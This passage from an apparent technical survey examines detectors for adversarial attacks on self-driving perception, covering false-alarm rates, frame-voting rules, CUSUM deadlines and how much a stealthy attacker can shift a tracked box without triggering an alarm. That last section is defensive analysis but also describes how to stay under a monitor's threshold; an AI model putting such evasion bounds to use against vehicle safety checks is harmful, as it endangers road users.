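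| BDD100K | Unicorn | 10,876 | 4,900 |
| nuScenes | DualViewDistill | 426 | 510 |
| nuScenes | QTrack | 1,144 | 1,370 |

The nuScenes counts are lower partly because they cover only objects within 50 metres. These two trackers also found only 59% to 73% of the objects, and an object that a tracker never finds can't change identity. On BDD100K, ByteTrack made more than one identity switch for every two objects, if the validation videos are as busy as the rest of the dataset. Many switches would not trigger a check, but if one in ten did, ByteTrack's switches would cause about 400 alarms an hour.

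Several ordinary conditions make tracks break more often:

- **Low frame rate.** GeneralTrack, the tracker that the BDD100K study introduces, made 8,503 switches at the full frame rate and 11,584 when it received only every fourth frame. It had a quarter as many chances to switch, so the rate per frame rose more than fivefold.
- **Class errors.** Many trackers match only detections of the same class, so a bus that the detector briefly labels a truck loses its track. Allowing matches between classes cut switches by 36% for buses and 44% for riders, but by less than 2% for cars.
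- **Distance.** On *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a dataset from autonomous racing, identity switches and broken tracks almost doubled when the range grew from 80 to 130 metres, although this added only 20% more data.
- **Turns.** Man and colleagues point out that, while the vehicle turns at a junction, a person on the pavement can move through the image much as a crossing car would.

Performance also depends on where the vehicle drives. According to *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026), the detector CenterPoint has a mean average precision of 58% on nuScenes but 33% on TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks in more difficult conditions.

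Labels flicker from frame to frame, as boxes do. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested traffic sign recognition on video from Indian roads, largely at night. Three existing systems scored 90% to 94% on still images from these recordings but 61% to 70% on the continuous video, because the still images left out frames with severe glare or blur. The researchers' own system scored 73% in dense traffic, 61% in rain and 57% on unlit rural roads.

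That system takes a vote over a sign's last five labels, but the label still changed between successive observations 2.23% of the time. When the system also locked a label until strong evidence contradicted it, the rate fell to 0.69%. The system made 10,371 recognition decisions in a 55-minute test drive. At those rates, a check that raised an alarm at every label change would have raised about 230 alarms without locking and 70 with it.

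The closest measurements for segmentation come from drones. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that 16% to 29% of pixels changed label between sampled frames, depending on the network. Correcting for the camera's movement reduced one network's average across five scenes only from 30% to 26%.

More accurate detectors are not necessarily more stable. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) measured how much the confidence, position, size and heading of detections vary over time. It found that multi-frame input and more varied training images, which improve accuracy, did little to improve stability.

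### The flicker assertion

Flicker can be useful for finding a detector's mistakes. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote short functions that examine a model's output and report a likely error. Their flicker assertion works in three steps:

1. It gives each new box an identifier, which the box keeps as long as it persists from frame to frame.
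2. It records when each identifier is present and when it is absent.
3. It raises an alarm if an identifier changes between present and absent more than once within T seconds.

A car that drives into view changes the detector's output once, which is normal. An alarm occurs if the detector finds a car, loses it and finds it again within T seconds. The software can then fill the gap with a box averaged from the neighbouring frames.

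The researchers ran a common detector, SSD, on night video from a fixed street camera and checked 50 random alarms from the flicker assertion by hand. The detector had made a mistake in 96% of them. For a related assertion, which flags objects that appear only briefly, 88% of alarms were correct. The assertions also caught mistakes that the detector had made with high confidence, which a monitor based on low confidence would miss. Retraining the detector on 1,000 automatically corrected frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, raised its average precision from 34.4% to 49.9%.

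The 96% is the share of alarms that revealed a mistake by the detector. Nobody was attacking the camera, so all 50 alarms would have been false if the assertion had been used to detect attacks.

Its performance on a moving car is also unknown. The researchers did not use it on nuScenes because two frames per second is too slow to observe flicker. A moving camera makes it harder to follow a box from frame to frame, and passing vehicles often hide objects briefly.

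### Flashing emergency lights

Detector output can flicker severely and regularly without an attack. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, studied emergency vehicle lights after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car for 15 seconds with its emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on, and ran four detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that they were seeing a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors and to 0.03 in one frame for SSD.

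The effect also appeared with six other driver assistance cameras and a phone. To confirm the cause, the researchers measured the light with an optical sensor. Both the light and the detectors' confidence varied at about 1.3 cycles per second. The effect was worst in the dark. With the lights flashing, one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness.

Detection confidence also depended on the color of the lights. With blue lights, the confidence of the detector Faster R-CNN stayed above 0.9 in about 90% of frames, but with red and blue lights it fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Three trackers, including ByteTrack, did not make up for the lost detections.

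Flashing lights would probably set off many consistency checks, although the study does not show that they caused the Tesla crashes. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detectors, and driver distraction was a primary cause. An attacker could also use the same lights deliberately, producing images identical to those of a real emergency.

Feldman and colleagues propose a remedy, Caracetamol, that removes the flare from the image and combines a retrained detector with the original one. With two detectors, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and reduced the fluctuation by 0.33. Steadier detections should also reduce false alarms from a consistency check, though the researchers did not test one.

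### From an error rate to alarms per hour

Man and colleagues describe BDD100K's tracking set as 1,600 videos of 40 seconds with 130,000 objects. That is 17.8 hours of driving, or about 7,300 objects an hour, twelve times the 600 in the earlier example. At PercepGuard's false alarm rate of 5% per track, the result would be

7,300 × 0.05 = 365 false alarms an hour

or one every ten seconds. This calculation makes three assumptions:

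- Each object has one track and receives one verdict. Identity switches and PercepGuard's repeated verdicts could make the true number higher, but objects that are visible for fewer than about five frames receive no verdict.
- The 5% rate applies to every object. The sample behind it was more evenly balanced between classes than ordinary traffic, and the error rate may differ between classes.
- The videos are typical of the car's driving. An empty motorway would have far fewer objects.

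Most of these objects don't affect the car's driving, so a sensible system would act only on alarms about objects in the car's path. BDD100K doesn't directly give the number of objects in the path, but if a new one enters every 30 seconds, the car meets 120 an hour.

| Objects checked | Tracks per hour | False alarms per hour at 5% | Rate needed for one false alarm in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
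| All | 7,300 | 365 | 1 in 7.3 million tracks |
| In the car's path | 120 | 6 | 1 in 120,000 tracks |

Even with the narrower scope, the false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of 6,000. Better tuning alone is very unlikely to achieve this, and all the published rates for checks on tracks come from tests far too small to measure a rate of 1 in 120,000.

### Why several bad frames in a row are common

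The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after several bad frames in a row. This helps less than it seems to, because missed detections cluster in consecutive frames.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from KITTI. A lidar detector lost a car for three time steps and then found it again, probably because the car was far away and its black paint absorbed the laser light. Suppose the tracker was 99.9% sure that the car existed before the misses. If it treats the misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, its new estimate is

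0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

The tracker would now treat the car as probably gone or never there. Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which tends to persist from one step to the next. Objects are detectable 95% of the time on average, and any departure from this average halves at each step. With these settings, the estimated probability that the car is there stays at 0.875.

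The same model shows how much persistence weakens a rule that waits for several bad frames. After a miss, the chance of another miss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%, so long runs are much more common:

| Frames in a row | All missed, if misses are independent | All missed, if misses persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.38% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.015% |

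Suppose a check covers all 7,300 objects an hour, each visible for 5 seconds at 20 frames per second. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, it would have to require 7 missed frames in a row if misses were independent, but 27 if they persist. That raises the delay from 0.35 seconds to 1.35, and a vehicle at 30 mph travels 13 metres in the extra second. The settings are Motro and Ghosh's illustration rather than measurements, and real misses may persist for longer, since a car can stay hidden behind a van for several seconds.

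Emergency lights are a more extreme case. At 24 frames per second, a light that flashes 1.3 times a second has a cycle of about 18 frames. If the detector loses the car in 20% of frames, and those frames are consecutive, it misses about four per cycle. A rule that waits for three bad frames would then raise an alarm more than once a second.

### How many alarms would be real

Rare attacks make the problem worse. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that come from real attacks:

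P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

Counted per hour of driving, with A attacks, a detection rate D and F false alarms, this becomes

share of real alarms = D × A / (D × A + F)

Nobody knows how often cars will meet attacks. One attack in 10,000 hours would be one in 300,000 miles at 30 mph, which is further than most cars ever travel. One in 100 hours might describe a car that someone is deliberately targeting. With a detection rate of 99%, the shares are:

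| False alarms | One attack in 10,000 hours | One attack in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 365 an hour | 1 in 3.7 million alarms | 1 in 37,000 |
| 6 an hour | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 9% | 91% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% barely changes these figures, while reducing false alarms improves them almost in proportion. Yet most studies of these checks focus on detection rates.

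Comparing alarms across cars could help identify their causes. If many cars raise an alarm at the same billboard, the cause is probably something at that place. It could still be ordinary, such as a bump in the road or low sun, but one person could inspect the place for the whole fleet.

### What the car should do after an alarm

The right response depends on the share of alarms that are real. If a response prevents harm H in a real attack and causes harm C after a false alarm, it is worthwhile only when

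share real × H > (1 − share real) × C

If 9% of alarms are real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by responding to a real one is at least about ten times the harm caused by responding to a false one. The required ratio rises to about 61,000 if only 1 in 61,000 alarms is real.

Logging an alarm has almost no downside, so it makes sense even when nearly all alarms are false. Kang and colleagues logged alarms to choose frames for retraining, although they also suggest that an assertion could shut down an autopilot.

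Slowing down slightly also causes little disruption if it happens rarely, and it gives the system more time to gather evidence. At six false alarms an hour, though, the car would slow down about every ten minutes for no visible reason.

Handing control to the driver works only if the driver is paying attention, and the road patch study assumed an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds. A driver who receives several pointless warnings an hour will probably start to ignore them or switch the system off. A driverless car can't hand control to a driver.

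Braking hard is the most dangerous response to a false alarm because a following car may hit the vehicle from behind. It also gives attackers a new method, since they could trigger the check, perhaps with emergency lights bought online, without creating a convincing false object.

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The complaints were about driver assistance in general, not attack checks, and they don't give a rate per hour. But they suggest that even fairly rare unexpected braking is unacceptable in a large fleet. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings on emergency lights, NHTSA replied that it knew of driver assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing lights in some circumstances.

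Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded her earlier path each time. Once it detected the emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. A flicker check might have detected the changing labels, but a rule that waited for more evidence would have added to the delay.

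An alarm can be taken to mean only that perception is unreliable at the moment, whatever the cause. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) treats glare, raindrops on the lens and dirt on signs alongside deliberate attacks, because a misread stop sign is equally dangerous in each case. Under this definition, many of the alarms counted above would be correct, including those near emergency vehicles. An alarm of this kind justifies mild responses, such as slowing down or giving more weight to radar.

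### The missing long drives

No published study appears to have run any of these checks on a long drive without attacks. Mishra and colleagues tested a sign recogniser on a 55-minute drive, and the 8.6 hours of driving recorded for PhySense were of scenes with patches, screens and projections.

A check must run through about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm to establish with 95% confidence that its rate is at most one per 1,000 hours. BDD100K's tracking videos total only 17.8 hours, so even if a check raised no false alarms in them, its true rate could still be as high as one every six hours.

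A manufacturer could collect 3,000 hours of driving by running a check on 100 cars for 30 hours each. The check would only log its alarms, so false ones would do no harm, and engineers could review the video around each alarm. The log would also show whether alarms cluster in certain places or weather, unlike an average rate per track.

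## Whether the alarm comes in time to stop

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but an alarm that comes too late for the car to stop can at best make a collision less severe. The number of frames a check can use and still leave time to stop depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance at which its cameras first capture the attacked object.

### The time budget

Suppose a car travelling at speed v first sees the object at distance D. After an alarm it needs tᵣ seconds before the brakes act, and then it slows down at rate a. It covers v × tᵣ before braking and v²/2a while braking. Dividing the remaining distance by the speed gives the time available for detection:

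time budget = (D − v × tᵣ − v²/2a) / v

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres to stop. If it first sees the object at 60 metres, the alarm must come within the next 37 metres, which the car covers in 2.7 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 80 frames in that time.

PercepGuard uses five frames, which take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. That leaves plenty of time to stop, as does the one second they would take at the 5 frames per second of its test videos. An alarm after 65 frames at 10 frames per second would come far too late, because the car would have driven 90 metres and passed the object.

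The budget shrinks quickly under less favourable conditions:

| Speed | First sight | Reaction time | Braking | Time budget | Frames at 30 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 60 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 2.7 s | 80 |
| 50 km/h | 60 m | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 1.5 s | 45 |
| 50 km/h | 60 m | 2.5 s (a human driver) | 6 m/s² | 0.7 s | 20 |
| 50 km/h | 25 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 0.14 s | 4 |
| 100 km/h | 60 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | none | none |
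| 100 km/h | 150 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 2.6 s | 78 |

At 100 km/h the car needs 78 metres to stop. If it first detects the object at 60 metres, it hits the object at 53 km/h even if the alarm is instant. With these brakes and this reaction time, the car can stop within 60 metres only if it is travelling at 86 km/h or less.

The row with first sight at 25 metres is realistic for a small object. In the 2023 road measurements, YOLO v3 detected an unaltered stop sign in only about 80% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. With that detector, a check that needs five frames would slightly exceed the budget at 50 km/h.

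The formula assumes that the car detects the object in some form and that stopping is the right response. If a sticker hides a sign until the car is 8 metres away, D is 8 metres and the budget is negative. With an appearing attack, the alarm has to come before the car brakes for the false object. Baidu Apollo's tracker accepts an object after four frames, so the car might already be braking when a five-frame check finishes. An alarm one or two frames late would do little harm in that case, since the car could release the brakes.

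### What VisionGuard's frame numbers mean

Han and colleagues drove their small vehicle towards a sign from 10 metres away at 5 m/s. VisionGuard issued its warning at frame 35 and its alarm at frame 40. These must be frames of the vehicle's camera, which ran at 30 per second, because at the simulations' 10 frames per second the vehicle would have been 10 metres past the sign by frame 40. The alarm therefore came after 1.33 seconds, 3.3 metres before the sign.

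The vehicle can stop before the sign only if it starts braking within a quarter of a second of the alarm. Braking at 6 m/s² from 5 m/s takes 2.1 metres, which leaves 1.25 metres for reaction. With a reaction time of half a second, the vehicle would stop 1.25 metres beyond the sign, and the overshoot is that small only because the vehicle was slow. The time budget for this test is 1.1 seconds, or 32 frames, so even the warning came too late.

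The same 1.33 seconds would leave enough time to stop at 50 km/h with the sign first visible at 60 metres, but only if the attack began to disturb the car's motion as soon as the sign came into view.

The frame numbers of the simulated alarms include time before the attack could have any effect. The default runs apparently began at a standstill, since the paper describes one variation as raising the starting speed from 0 to 5 (it gives no unit). With that change, the alarms for three attacks came at frames 35 to 40 instead of frames 50 to 65.

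The interval between warning and alarm is a better guide to the delay. It was 3 seconds for two of the seven attack settings, 2.5 seconds for three, and a second or less for the other two. At 50 km/h with first sight at 60 metres, a 3-second interval would leave too little time to stop. A 2.5-second interval would leave enough time, with less than 0.2 seconds to spare, but only if the warning came at first sight.

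The paper's comparison with other defences gives these detection latencies:

| Defence | Latency, SLAP (hides the sign) | Latency, ShapeShifter (changes its class) | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 7.22 s | no detection | 117 ms |
| PercepGuard | no detection | 6.73 s | 32 ms |
| VisionGuard | 6.54 s | 5.03 s | 3.1 ms |

The 6.73 seconds for PercepGuard look odd because the same paper gives its detection time as 128 to 160 milliseconds, or four to five frames of computation. The latencies are probably counted from the start of each ten-second run, since VisionGuard's own 6.54 and 5.03 seconds match alarms at frames 65 and 50 in the main tests. Han and colleagues don't state when timing starts, but no other reading fits both sets of numbers. PercepGuard's 6.73 seconds would then include the time before the detector had found and mislabelled the sign.

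The 128 to 160 milliseconds are also misleading because they include only computing time. At 10 frames per second, a camera needs about half a second to deliver five frames. To compare the defences properly, the researchers would have to measure each delay from the first frame in which the attack changed the detector's output.

### Rules that wait for more frames

A check can turn its verdicts on single frames into an alarm in several ways.

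**Consecutive frames.** The check raises an alarm after k suspicious frames in a row. One unsuspicious frame resets the count.

**The tracker's deletion age.** Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, tied k to the number of missed frames after which a tracker deletes an object. They reasoned that the tracker absorbs any shorter attack, so only a longer one deserves an alarm. Their check runs the detector on each frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels, measures the difference D between the two outputs, and computes

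y = Πᵢ sgn(Dᵢ − θ)

The product is meant to be positive only if every frame exceeds the threshold θ. As printed, however, the sign function gives −1 below the threshold, so the signs of two unsuspicious frames cancel out and one suspicious frame among three would trigger the alarm. A function that gives 0 below the threshold and 1 above it would implement the rule.

Tracker hijacking needs only two or three attacked frames, so a rule that waits for the full deletion age would miss it. Li and Velipasalar used three frames because of that attack. Accuracy against a strong digital attack rose from 72% with single frames to 85% with three. However, another table in the paper gives almost 84% for what appears to be the same single-frame method, so the true gain may be much smaller. Against added noise and brightness changes, using three frames raised accuracy by five to six points.

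**Majority vote.** Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, extended the other VisionGuard, the single-image detector, to video. Their version, VisionGuard*, brightens each image of a traffic sign and checks whether the classifier's output changes much. It calls the sign adversarial if at least half of the last T images look suspicious. These are the shares of frames it judged correctly in videos of stop signs:

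| Images in the vote | Clean signs | Signs with adversarial stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 87.4% | 97.3% |
| T = 3 | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| T = 10 | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| T = 30 | 90.4% | 99.8% |
| All images so far | 93.0% | 99.8% |

Voting over a full second of video reduced the false alarm rate only from 12.6% of frames to 9.6%. If the errors were independent, a vote over 30 images would be wrong less than once in a million frames. The videos lasted 12 seconds on average and began about 15 metres from the sign, so the camera approached at roughly walking pace and neighbouring images were nearly identical, which helps explain why the errors persist. A car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop within 15 metres.

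Kaur and colleagues also prove that a vote beats a single image if the errors are independent, each image is right with probability p > 0.5, and the number of images L satisfies

L > 2 × [ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

The paper's formula gives 81 images for p = 0.6 and 10 for p = 0.9, although the paper's own examples contradict it by giving half as many. At 30 frames per second, 81 images would use up the entire budget at 50 km/h with a first sighting at 60 metres. But the formula gives a sufficient number of images, not the minimum. With p = 0.6, a majority vote over three independent images is already right 64.8% of the time.

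CUSUM (cumulative sum) is the standard name for the running sum of residuals introduced at the start, with its allowance b and threshold θ.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) contrasts CUSUM with the chi-squared test, which evaluates each time step separately. CUSUM doesn't reset to zero after one unsuspicious frame, so it can detect an attack that works intermittently.

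The table compares the rules for a simple check that flags 5% of a benign object's frames. In CUSUM, r is 1 for a flagged frame and 0 for an unflagged one, and b = 0.5. The figures are averages for one object at 30 frames per second, with frames treated as independent.

| Rule | Frames to alarm if the check flags 90% of attacked frames | Frames to alarm if it flags 60% | Time between false alarms |
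|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged frame | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 s |
| 3 in a row | 3.7 | 9.1 | 4.7 min |
| 3 of the last 5 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 54 s |
| CUSUM, θ = 1 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 4.5 min |
| 5 in a row | 6.9 | 30 | 31 h |
| CUSUM, θ = 2 | 6.1 | 16 | 27 h |

Waiting two or three extra frames before raising the alarm lengthens the time between false alarms from minutes to more than a day, and a car at 50 km/h travels only about a metre farther while waiting. The actual intervals would be far shorter, because false alarms cluster and a street contains many objects.

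The choice of rule matters most when the check is weak. If the check flags 60% of frames, a rule that requires five flagged frames in a row takes 30 frames on average to raise the alarm, because each miss restarts the count. CUSUM with θ = 2 takes about half as long. The majority vote is faster still but raises more false alarms.

Very long runs of flagged frames are rare. If a tracker deletes objects after 60 missed frames and the check requires 60 flagged frames in a row, then at a 90% flag rate the alarm would come after about 5,600 frames on average, or three minutes. Even at a 99% flag rate, it would take an average of 83 frames.

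Robot experiments confirm that most of the delay comes from waiting for enough flagged steps to raise an alarm. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) used rules of two flagged steps out of two and three out of six. The average delay was 0.35 seconds for attacks on sensors and 0.61 seconds for attacks on motors and steering, although the test statistic usually crossed its threshold one control step after the attack began. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.35 seconds and 8.5 metres in 0.61 seconds.

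*OT-DETECT* (2026) proves a version of the trade-off between false alarms and delay for CUSUM. Raising the threshold strengthens the guarantee against false alarms, but the upper limit on the average delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold.

### A deadline that moves with the danger

A fixed detection rule has to be fast enough for the worst case, so it raises avoidable false alarms when the road ahead is clear. *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Akowuah and Kong, 2021) instead adjusts the rule to a detection deadline, the earliest time at which the system could reach an unsafe state. For example, the detector can collect evidence for longer when the car is 200 metres from an obstacle than when it is 50 metres away.

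Their system has three parts:

1. A neural network predicts the next readings of a car's sensors, such as wheel speed, from earlier readings of several related sensors.
2. A deadline estimator takes the current reading, assumes that it will change at the fastest rate found in past data, and computes when it could become unsafe.
3. A lookup table gives the CUSUM allowance b, which the researchers call the drift, that should detect an attack before the deadline. A smaller drift makes the sum grow faster, which shortens the delay and raises the number of false alarms.

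They simulated attacks on 2.5 hours of sensor data from a real car, recorded 20 times a second. The table shows average detection delays in seconds:

| Attack on the sensor | Drift 0.2 | Drift 0.4 | Drift 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Reports a fixed value | 1.31 | 1.78 | 3.13 |
| Changes the value gradually | 1.57 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Alternates true and false values | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.54 |
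| Delays the data by 10 s | 2.21 | 2.37 | 2.76 |
| Replays old data | 0.42 | 1.64 | 4.63 |

At 50 km/h, with the reaction time and brakes used above, the system has 1.94 seconds to raise an alarm if the car is to stop before an obstacle 50 metres away. With a drift of 0.4, the alarm would come just in time for five of the six attacks, but the system would not detect the delayed data in time with any drift in the table. At 200 metres it has 12.7 seconds, so it could use a drift of 0.8 and raise fewer false alarms. In the tests, the system missed no attacks with drifts between 0.2 and 0.8, although some alarms came late.

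Akowuah and Kong say their system detects the gradual attack within one second at a drift of up to 0.25, but their table gives a delay of 1.57 seconds even at 0.2. Their deadline formula also wrongly multiplies the current reading by the rate of change instead of adding the change to it. For a car at 100 km/h that can gain at most 10 km/h per second, the formula predicts 1,100 km/h after one second, so the resulting deadlines would be much too short. They note that their system works with any method of estimating the deadline, so a corrected formula could replace this one.

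Two later systems change the length of a window instead of the drift. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the one in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* in simulators and on a reduced-scale autonomous vehicle. The one in *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS* (Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong, 2023) sums the residuals over a window that shortens as the deadline approaches. Longer windows gave fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. In one example, an attack began at 10 seconds and the deadline was 16 seconds. With a fixed window, the alarm always came at 17.5 seconds, while with the adjustable one it could come in time.

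Akowuah and colleagues exclude attacks on a car's computer vision. Applying the idea to cameras raises a problem because the deadline depends on knowing what the car might hit. If the camera supplies that information, a patch that hides a pedestrian also removes the reason for a short deadline, so the check slows down when speed matters most. Radar, lidar or a map could supply the distance instead. The deadline could also be set by assuming that something may be standing just beyond the distance at which the detector is reliable.

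Shorter deadlines near obstacles would also concentrate false alarms there. In city traffic a car is almost always near an obstacle, so the system would often run at its most sensitive setting.

### Harm done before the alarm

Detection delay means little if an attacker can stay below the alarm threshold indefinitely. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes measuring the most harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm, and plotting it against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one is the one that limits an undetected attacker to less harm, regardless of detection rates.

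The measure shows how much the choice of prediction matters for a camera check. If CUSUM monitors a car's box that is 100 pixels wide, with r = 1 − IoU, an attacker who shifts the box sideways by s pixels from its predicted position produces a residual of 2s/(100 + s). Ignoring ordinary errors, the sum never grows as long as this residual stays at or below the allowance b.

Let s be the largest deviation from the predicted position that the check allows in one frame. If the prediction comes from independent evidence, the total shift can't exceed s. If the check extrapolates at constant velocity from the reported boxes, each prediction includes the earlier shifts, so the attacker can add to them in every frame. The total shift can then reach s × n(n + 1)/2 after n frames.

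| Allowance b | Largest shift with independent evidence | Shift after 3 frames, predicted from reported boxes | Shift after 10 frames, predicted from reported boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.6 pixels | 15 pixels | 141 pixels |
| 0.1 | 5.3 pixels | 32 pixels | 289 pixels |
| 0.2 | 11 pixels | 67 pixels | 611 pixels |

With an allowance of b = 0.1, the attacker could move the box by a third of its width in a tenth of a second without raising the sum above zero. Halving the allowance only halves the shift and lets more ordinary detection errors accumulate into false alarms. Changing the source of the prediction reduces the harm after ten frames by a factor of 55.

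The same measure can also give a time limit. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) computes how long a system can stay safe under an undetected attack, using a model of four connected water tanks as its example. If OpenPilot's steering limit were the only check against a road patch, the safe time would be roughly 0.7 seconds, which is how quickly the car can leave a highway lane. The system would have to detect the attack and correct the steering within that time.

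These calculations assume an attacker who can choose every error exactly. An attacker using a printed patch has much less control, so the harm is probably smaller in practice. The measure also counts only how often false alarms occur, not the harm an alarm can cause, such as a needless stop.
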